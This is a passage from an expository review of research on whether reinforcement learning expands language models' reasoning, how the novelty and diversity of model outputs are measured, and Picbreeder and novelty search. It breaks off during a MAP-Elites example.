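A model given many attempts at an AIME problem may also guess the answer, which is always a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Leaving aside one unclear case, they found valid reasoning from the base model on 5 of 6 problems and from the trained model on 4 of 6. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since almost no program passes a full set of tests by luck.

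To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and training raises this to 100 percent on one and lowers it to 0 percent on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 2 to 50 percent, but the average pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 percent.

Training can produce this outcome by reinforcing whatever already works most often. If a model uses one correct method in 20 percent of its answers and another in 1 percent, the first earns rewards 20 times as often. Once nearly every answer uses the first method, whole groups of answers are correct, so the advantages are zero and nothing restores the second method, which may have been the only one that works on some harder problem. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) define this sharpening as growth in the ratio between the probabilities of a common correct answer and a rare one. They reduced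 it by computing some updates with deliberately worsened parameters, which raised pass@256 without lowering single-attempt accuracy. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from the algorithm. Models also lose variety in open-ended writing after pretraining, although no program can check which answer is right in that setting.

Yue and colleagues doubt that lost variety is the whole explanation, because raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. They also point to the number of possible answers. A Go program can start from random moves and still win some games, but a language model that wrote random tokens would never solve anything, so it needs pretraining to find any correct answers. Answers far from what the model learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back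 towards answers like those it learned in pretraining.

From all this, Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer of $T$ tokens is under a model:

$$\text{PPL} = P(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the whole answer $y$ to problem $x$, and the exponent turns it into an average per token. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, like the answers that the base model itself tends to write. But this check covered only two problems, and perplexity is an average, so it can hide a few very unlikely tokens. In a 1,000-token answer, lowering one token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4 percent but makes the whole answer a million times less probable.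 Low perplexity therefore does not show that the base model would produce the answer in any practical number of samples.

Distillation, which trains a model on worked answers from a stronger one, did raise the whole curve of a 7-billion-parameter model above that of its base version. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning could do the same.

### Tasks that begin at zero

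In 2025, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA tried more reinforcement learning with a method named Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, or ProRL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model had done poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the model stopped improving or began to get worse, and describes a successor that samples more answers instead of adding more steps.

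ProRL trained on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and from which examples. Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test, DELTA, from families of artificial programming problems. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 web game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. Programs have two main kinds of part: one removes a colour from the front of the tape and determines where the robot goes next, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the family the researchers studied most, the program had to accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

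A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it with ordinary GRPO produced no improvement. Sun and colleagues then tried partial credit, a reward equal to the share of tests that a program passed. The model began to improve but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost none of its programs passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

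This is the clearest case of a novel capability in the dispute, though it has limits. If each of the 100 test puzzles got 128 attempts, the base model failed all 12,800. That makes an average success rate above about 1 in 4,000 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out 1 in 100,000. The partial credit also supplied information that a pass-or-fail reward lacks, because it distinguishes a half-right program from an entirely wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can get past the zero-reward barrier with help from a more informative evaluator. The same recipe produced no complete solutions on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles.

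Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but not all easier puzzles worked. A model that first learned to recognise repeating colour patterns went on to master the sequence puzzles, while one that first learned to treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers did not, although the two kinds of practice were about equally difficult.

Another part of DELTA tests whether models can write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six skills separately, the same 4-billion-parameter model solved unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, 60 to 70 percent of the time, up from nearly zero. Its success rate stayed near zero on special starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. Sun and colleagues call these cases transformational, using Boden's term, but that label seems too strong. A fully correct simulator would handle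 them like any other starting condition, so the failure may come from errors in the programs and have little to do with creativity.

### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied how a model learns to combine functions that transform strings, much like the rotations and shifts that Zhao and colleagues used. The model first learned individual functions by next-token training, then practised compositions, $h(x) = g(f(x))$, through reinforcement learning. Afterwards it could perform compositions it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task in which the model knew only the individual functions. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. Reinforcement learning on single functions was not enough either, so the training problems had to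 require some composition.

They also argue that pass@k comparisons understate the benefits of reinforcement learning, because the pessimistic result holds only on tasks where the base model already does well with many attempts. This is a fair criticism of some of the evidence, since a base model that solves 96 percent of MATH500 problems within 256 attempts leaves almost nothing for training to add.

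In other experiments, composition was much harder to learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, models that had mastered two skills separately seldom solved problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first trained on worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part alone. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions, where direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3 percent. Training on compositions first reached about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 percent, with half as many training tokens in total.

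The zero-reward barrier could explain much of this disagreement. If a model applies each function correctly 40 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a chain of two 16 percent of the time but a chain of four only 2.6 percent of the time. A model that starts with short chains gets enough rewards to learn from, and what it learns may carry over to longer ones. The results of *Composition-RL* (2026) fit this explanation. On linked triples of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent when trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78 and 58 percent.

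In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, however, Ma and Anand (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved models' ability to combine operations but did not extend it to longer chains. Their models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, built programs from a fixed set of operations. They had first learned to combine these operations from a handful of examples that could not be solved by a shortcut. These studies do agree that a model needs some successes to build on. OpenAI's Sodarace experiment followed the same order, adding reinforcement learning only after the model could already design machines that move.

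### Moving the boundary with a little teaching

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to address the zero-reward barrier. For each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they sorted training problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, a stronger model supplied worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the smaller model's ability. The smaller model had solved half of these only after more than 32 attempts and had failed to solve the other half in 256. It trained on the solutions and then with ordinary GRPO.

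With the curriculum, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across MATH500 and two years of AIME, while with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also count 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and report that models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of them. The percentages are safer evidence than these counts. For one model, the count of unsolved problems is 86, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53. The base models would probably also have solved some of the 226 in a second batch of attempts.

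The worked solutions came from outside, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain, and distillation was already known to raise the curve. But distillation normally uses far more than 60 or so examples, which suggests that a small amount of well-targeted teaching can start a process that reinforcement learning continues.

The results for ordinary RLVR in the same experiment also complicate the sceptical view. Ordinary RLVR raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, slightly more than the curriculum did. On the same problems, it halved the score of a Llama model of about the same size, from 20 to 10 percent. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so single results are noisy, but a threefold rise would not be expected if training always narrowed what a model can solve.

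### A few decisions per answer

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the places in an answer where training makes a difference (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*). They gave a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version the same unfinished answer. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model.

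On 120 AIME problems, the base model succeeded in 10.0 percent of its attempts and the trained model in 19.3 percent. The hybrid took only about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model but reached 18.4 percent, about nine tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised its score to 13.2 percent. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score to 4.5 percent, so the benefit depended on choosing the right word at the right moment.

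Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly. They sampled whole answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of each answer's probability, so an answer twice as probable as another came up 16 times as often. On MATH500, this recovered between 18 and 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than make the base model's most probable answers more common, since the reward adds information about which answers are correct.

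With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61.5 percent, while the hybrid solved 67.5 percent. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created reasoning the base model lacked. The "different first choices" were often ones the base model would sometimes have made by itself.

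Many such small changes can still add up to a large one. If a solution depends on 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right half of the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. Raising its accuracy on each decision to 95 percent increases the success rate to 36 percent. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but testers would be unlikely to see it solve the whole problem.

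A run with a larger model supported the sceptical view. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps and tested it on 30 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is from 20 solved problems to 19, which is too small to show that the model lost any ability. The trained model still solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, and Verma cancelled a longer run as a result. Verma warns that the sample is small and notes that the test does not cover ProRL's recipe of longer training on more varied tasks.

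Verma's token measurements agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. In a sample of 2,048 tokens, the half on which the base model was most uncertain accounted for 99.8 percent of the change that training made.

### From small models to frontier training

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Developers of leading models train larger models for longer and on more varied tasks. They rarely release the base versions, so outsiders cannot plot the same pass@k curves for these models.

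The zero-reward barrier exists at any model size, because a group of answers that all fail teaches a large model as little as a small one. But a stronger base model fails completely on fewer problems, so the same algorithm has more successes to learn from. The point at which a base model overtakes its trained version is much less likely to carry over to larger models, because it already varies between small models, tests and training recipes. Yue and colleagues also note that the models they studied received only one pass-or-fail reward per answer. An agent that runs its code, reads the error messages and tries again gets information that was in neither its pretraining data nor such a reward.

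Developers can also train a model in stages. Easier problems or partial credit might raise its success rate on a hard task from one in a million to one in a thousand, and further training could then make it reliable. Each stage would count as sharpening, since the model could already succeed occasionally when the stage began. But the finished model would do something that the original could not have done in any realistic number of attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model that solved Manufactoria puzzles probably learned to do so in much this way.

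## Measuring novelty and sameness in what models write

The experiments on reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a program can check. A story or a product name has no correct answer, so researchers have to compare texts to judge whether a model writes anything new. Some compare a model's text with its training data, and others compare many answers to the same request, from one model or several. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

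### Distance from the training data

The simplest measure counts word sequences. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the OLMo and Pythia families, whose training data is public. The models completed stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with everyday objects. The researchers measured each text's originality, the share of its word sequences that never occur in the training data. They used sequences of four to six words because very short sequences almost always occur in the data and long ones almost never do.

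A random string of words would be almost perfectly original by this count. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combine originality $o$ with a quality score $q$, both between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

The harmonic mean of originality and quality stays close to the lower of the two, so a text needs both to score well. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 gets 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. GPT-4o rated quality, and its ratings correlated moderately with people's, at 0.53 to 0.62 depending on the task.

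On the practical problems, 52 percent of the five-word sequences from a base model with 7 billion parameters were new, compared with 60 percent in human solutions. The gap in quality was larger, with the model scoring 0.46 and people 0.91. The final version of the study, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2026), added a third model family and found that only some base models write less novel text than people. Larger models and models given further training did better, mainly because their output was of higher quality.

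The comparison with human writing is not quite fair, however. In poetry, 71 percent of the five-word sequences from the assistant version of the same OLMo model were new, compared with 36 percent of those in the human lines. Part of that gap may come from the method, which counts a human line as copied if the line was already on the web and ended up in the training data.

Counting sequences also misses paraphrase. An old joke in fresh words looks original, while a new argument in stock phrases does not. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They use an embedding $\phi$, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The novelty of a text $y$ is its distance from the nearest document $d$ in the training data $\mathcal{C}$:

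$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for two texts whose vectors point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Davydov and colleagues divide a text's similarity to the training data by the typical similarity of human text, so a score above 1 means the text is closer to the training data than human writing usually is.

Nonsense can count as novel, so some tests included only correct answers. That doesn't fully solve the problem. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The assistant version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, which is far more novel because lower scores mean more novelty. The scoring counted both as correct, although the reference answer was that gum passes through. Embeddings can also miss novelty. A proof with one error and its corrected version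 would have almost identical embeddings, even though the correction might be the discovery.

Both studies found that assistant training moved a model's texts further from its training data. The models in this comparison were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The result is surprising because the same kind of training tends to make a model's answers more similar to each other.

### Variety across repeated answers

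Measuring variety does not require the training data, so researchers can do it with any model. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, sample ten answers and group those that mean the same. They add up the probabilities in each group $C_i$ and compute the semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

The measure gives 1.61 for five equally likely ideas and 0.20 for two ideas with probabilities of 95 and 5 percent. In a test on 50 practical problems, it matched human judgments of which model had the broader ideas more closely than word-based measures did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.56, and the word-based measures scored 0.34 to 0.37.

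Variety scores don't measure whether any single answer is new. A model would get a perfect score for reciting a different famous poem each time and the lowest score for repeating one original poem.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models the same 1,100 requests, ten times each. They wrote 100 of the requests and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A classifier applied this test and agreed with human labels 79 percent of the time.

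GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. In five sample answers about the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota every time, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Small models varied more. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave 6.74 different answers, and one with 405 billion gave 3.20. But some of the small model's different answers were low quality, and it scored lower than the large one on a measure that also counts quality, at 2.81 against 3.39 out of 10.

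The comparison is between one model and a group of people. A person asked eight times to name the best car would probably give the same answer each time, and nobody would call that unimaginative. Repetition matters more for a model because millions of people may ask it the same question.

### Sameness between models

Users could get around this by consulting several models, if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users and reported 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: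 Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these similarities should not be judged against those between answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whatever ideas they contain. When Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect survives, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

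Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Of the 2,150 answers that they shared from 43 models, 90.2 percent mentioned a river, only 3.3 percent mentioned weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. The share mentioning rivers is still high, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

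In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether models' answers are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared only models from different companies released at around the same time. One test was the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that involves listing unusual uses for an object such as a brick. The average distance between models' answers on this task fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The downward trend appeared in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models.

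The trend is therefore unlikely to depend on a few unusual models, but it may not reflect a change in the models' ideas. Each model answered each request only once, and Patel and colleagues turned each full list of uses into a single embedding. The distance could fall just because newer models format their lists more alike.

### More original individually, more uniform collectively

Models do much better on a different kind of test. In the 1990s the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals on another planet. Most of the creatures had legs, two matching sides and other features of animals on Earth, even when professional science-fiction writers invented them. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gave this task to ten models, with six versions of the prompt and 30 descriptions for each. Three other models judged ten features of every creature, such as its senses,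 movement and reproduction. A feature earned a point only if it differed in kind from the usual one on Earth, so a creature that rolled would earn a point for movement, but one that walked on six legs would not.

Average scores out of 10 ranged from 3.28 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.55 for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3. On the plainest version of the prompt, 100 people recruited online averaged 1.93 and the models averaged between 2.16 and 6.88, though the difference between people and the lowest-scoring model could be due to chance. When the prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth's as possible, every model scored at least 8.68, so the models write more ordinary creatures by default but can depart much further from Earth's when asked.

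The human result is a weak benchmark. Any feature missing from a description scores zero, which favours long answers, and the participants' small fixed payment gave them little reason to write at length. The models' training data probably also includes a lot of science fiction, so a rolling creature with a distributed brain could score well for differing from Earth's animals even if a model copied it from a novel.

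Even if the models' advantage is real, it doesn't conflict with the evidence of sameness. Suppose ten people each invent a creature that differs from Earth's animals in two ways, and each person picks a different two. A model invents ten creatures, all floating, brainless spheres that feed on radiation. Each of the model's creatures is more original than any of the people's, but all ten are the same idea. AlienBench scores each creature separately, so its scores would not reflect the repetition.

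Word tests show this pattern in real models. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that six open models, with help from prompting, averaged about the 88th percentile of human scores. Yet without any intervention, each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of all the words it wrote. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families.

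The pattern can carry over to people who use the models. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which writers who received ideas from an AI system wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were also more alike.

### Why answers converge

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues attribute sameness partly to likelihood training, which they say pushes a model towards a single response to each prompt. This is implausible for pretraining, which pulls a model towards the proportions in its data, but it fits better with the next stage, in which developers train the model on sample answers. If the training set contains one joke about coffee, the loss keeps falling as the probability of that joke approaches 1.

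Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a second cause, which is that the people who rate answers prefer typical text. Developers use these ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true value $r_{\text{true}}$ plus a bonus of $\alpha \log q(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the base model. The bonus is larger for answers that the base model finds more probable. With the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, at weight $\lambda$, the best possible model is then

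$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; q(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\lambda}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Among equally good answers the last factor is the same, so only the exponent matters. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6. A base model that tells two equally good jokes 60 and 40 percent of the time will then shift to 92 and 8 percent, as if its temperature had been lowered to one sixth. Without the bonus, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

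To check for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may be for real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in other ways and typical text is often clearer.

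Reward models may add their own bias. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer.

None of this fully explains why models from different companies converge. Jiang and colleagues suggest the cause may be shared data or training on other models' output, but they could not check because the companies don't publish their data.

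### Getting the variety back

*PRISM* (2026) points out that sameness also holds back reinforcement learning, because the model keeps sampling variants of the same solution. The most obvious remedy is a higher temperature. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2, originality kept increasing, but quality eventually fell enough to lower the combined score. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2, with a filter called min-p that removes the least plausible tokens, but 61.2 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

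Changing the prompt can increase variety. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that telling three leading models to be original helped only slightly. When they asked for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. When Schaeffer and colleagues used prompts that asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

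Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The reasoning is that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes like the one the model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that in creative writing this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Assistant training had therefore made many answers rare without removing them from the model.

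It is less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 percent with the simple request and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Listing facts is a different task from writing jokes, but the result suggests that much of the benefit may come from asking for a list.

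CreativityNeuro changes a model's weights without further training. Schapiro, Park and colleagues run the model on prompts such as "Surprise me" and on others such as "Be precise". For each set of prompts, they score every weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it. They then find the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others, and increase them by a fixed proportion.

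The method raised scores on the word test by up to 14 human percentile points, though this probably overstates the gain because the researchers picked the best settings for each model. The ten most common words in a model's output fell from 25.5 to 15.3 percent of the total. In a separate study, 720 human raters found the modified models' unusual uses for objects more original and surprising but less useful. Similarity between a model's answers fell by only 2.4 percent on that task, and by 5.5 percent when the models invented game-show challenges.

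The changes also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 3.13 percentage points. Schapiro, Park and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding the weights that seemed most important for MMLU questions from the changes, but the scores fell by another 0.71 points. They conclude that the same weights serve both originality and factual recall, though their way of scoring weights may also be too crude to separate the two.

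## Picbreeder, novelty search and the case against fixed objectives

Higher temperatures and different prompts can make a model's answers more varied, but someone still has to decide which answers to keep and build on. Most search algorithms keep whatever comes closest to a goal. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley has long argued that this is often a mistake. His argument began with Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures.

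### How an alien face became a car

Stanley and his students at the University of Central Florida opened the Picbreeder website to the public in August 2007. Visitors saw 15 variations on an image and typically clicked the one they found most interesting (Quanta Magazine, 2019). The program then mutated that image to produce 15 new ones. Users could also select several images as parents. Anyone who liked a result could publish it, and other users could "branch" it, which meant continuing its evolution.

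Each Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network that takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the colour at that point (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). The network combines simple mathematical functions, such as sine waves, which produce repeating stripes, and bell curves, which produce symmetrical shapes. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutates the network by changing the strengths of its connections and sometimes adding new parts, so images can become more complex over time.

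Random networks of this kind draw smooth patterns that don't look like anything in particular, but Picbreeder's users found faces, butterflies, planets and a skull. By August 2010 they had published over 7,500 images, 88 percent of which branched from earlier ones. A published image took an average of 151 generations to evolve, while the average session lasted only about 20 generations, so users were reaching images that none of them would have had the patience to breed alone. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

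Stanley found the car while trying to breed alien faces from one that another user had published. The eyes happened to move down until they looked like wheels, and he kept selecting in that direction until he had a race car. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he told his university, UCF (2015).

### The argument against objectives

Someone trying to breed a picture of a car would probably not have started with a face. Stanley and his former student Joel Lehman turned this observation into a general argument in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011). An evolutionary algorithm with a goal scores candidates by how close they come to it and breeds the best ones. This works well if every necessary step also looks like progress. But the stepping stones to an ambitious goal seldom resemble it, just as our flatworm ancestors did not resemble humans. A search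 for cars would therefore have given the alien face a low score and discarded it.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if following improvements towards the goal leads to a dead end. They expect more ambitious goals to be more deceptive, because it is harder to know what the steps towards them look like. They also point out that evolution, mathematics and technology have produced their greatest results without a single overall goal. These examples are weaker evidence, because evolution needed billions of years and individual inventors usually do have goals. The history of technology may therefore be evidence for having many competing goals rather than none.

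Picbreeder's records give the argument some support. Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images did not come from top-rated parents, so a site that kept only its best images would have lost many later successes. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image. But about four times as many users branched them, so the difference may be due more to the attention they received than to their being better starting points.

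Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ran a more direct test. They chose six images that users had bred and had the same algorithm try to reproduce each one, selecting candidates by their similarity to the target instead of by human choice. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation. The algorithm matched the simplest image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never matched the other three, which included a butterfly and the skull, although users had bred the skull in only 74 generations of 15 candidates.

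Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would have been worse, because the images that led to the eye looked nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower. This is their reply to the objection that the similarity score was poor.

The comparison is still biased in Picbreeder's favor, because nobody had asked its users for a skull. The skull's history involved about 1,100 candidates, but users went through some 2 million to produce all the published images, and Woolley and Stanley picked their targets from those images. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of image often failed too. Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder can't produce a skull on request, and say that its real achievement is to keep producing interesting images of some kind. That is a good reason to explore without a goal when many different results would be welcome, but it is less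 helpful to someone who needs one particular result.

The failure also depends on the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, reproduced Picbreeder images well when it started from a network with a suitable structure. So having a target did not by itself make the images unreachable.

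### Novelty search

If nobody can recognise the right stepping stones in advance, one option is to keep anything new and see where it leads. Lehman and Stanley made this into an algorithm called novelty search. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tests it on a simulated robot in a maze, where it works as follows:

1. Create a population of small random networks and let each one steer the robot for a fixed time.
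2. Record each robot's behaviour, which here means the place where it ends up.
3. Score each behaviour by how far it is from earlier ones.
4. Store the behaviour in a permanent archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Let the networks with the highest scores reproduce with mutations, and repeat from step 2.

The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it knows when to stop. The score is the sparseness of the region around a behaviour $x$,

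$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. Suppose $k$ is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. One that gets into an empty corridor, at distances of 20, 30 and 40, scores 30, even if the corridor leads away from the exit.

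The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the exit. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a version of the same algorithm that rewarded robots for ending near the exit. In 40 runs each, novelty search solved the maze 39 times and the goal-based version three times. Choosing parents at random solved it four times, so rewarding closeness to the exit did not help. Goal-based search got stuck because a robot in a dead end near the exit already had a good score, and any route out first lowered that score.

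A designer with a map could have fixed this by measuring the distance to the exit along the corridors instead of in a straight line. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading measure of progress can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that goals themselves are harmful. Lehman and Stanley respond that nobody has the equivalent of a map for ambitious problems.

Novelty search also relies on human knowledge, because someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Recording where a robot ends up is a natural choice if the task is to reach a place. When Lehman and Stanley instead recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could be the same distance from it. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route, however, worked about as well as recording only the last one.

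In a separate test with a simulated two-legged robot, controllers from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. Early robots all fall over, and rewarding the longest fall doesn't necessarily lead to walking. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, and a robot then has to stay upright to do something different.

### Keeping the best of each kind

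The common objection to searching for novelty alone is that the search will wander forever in a large space, because most new things are useless. In the maze experiment, walls helped by limiting where robots could go. Once robots had stopped in all the easy places, they could only do something new by steering better. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could get high scores by driving off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-based search. In another experiment, novelty search solved the most of 360 randomly generated mazes, but neither method could reliably solve more than a few of those with the longest routes.

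Quality-diversity algorithms address the objection by looking for many different solutions and trying to make each one good. *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (Lila Sciences, 2026) compares this to looking for restaurants. An ordinary algorithm finds the highest-rated restaurant in the city, while a quality-diversity algorithm finds the best one at each price level in each neighbourhood.

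The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses a few features, divides them into a grid and supplies a score. The algorithm keeps only the best solution it has found for each cell. Suppose the solutions are walking robots, the features are weight and number of legs, and the score is speed in metres per second. A short run might go like this:

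1. Two random designs start the grid: a light robot with two legs and a speed of 0.3, and a heavy one with four legs and a speed of 0.5.
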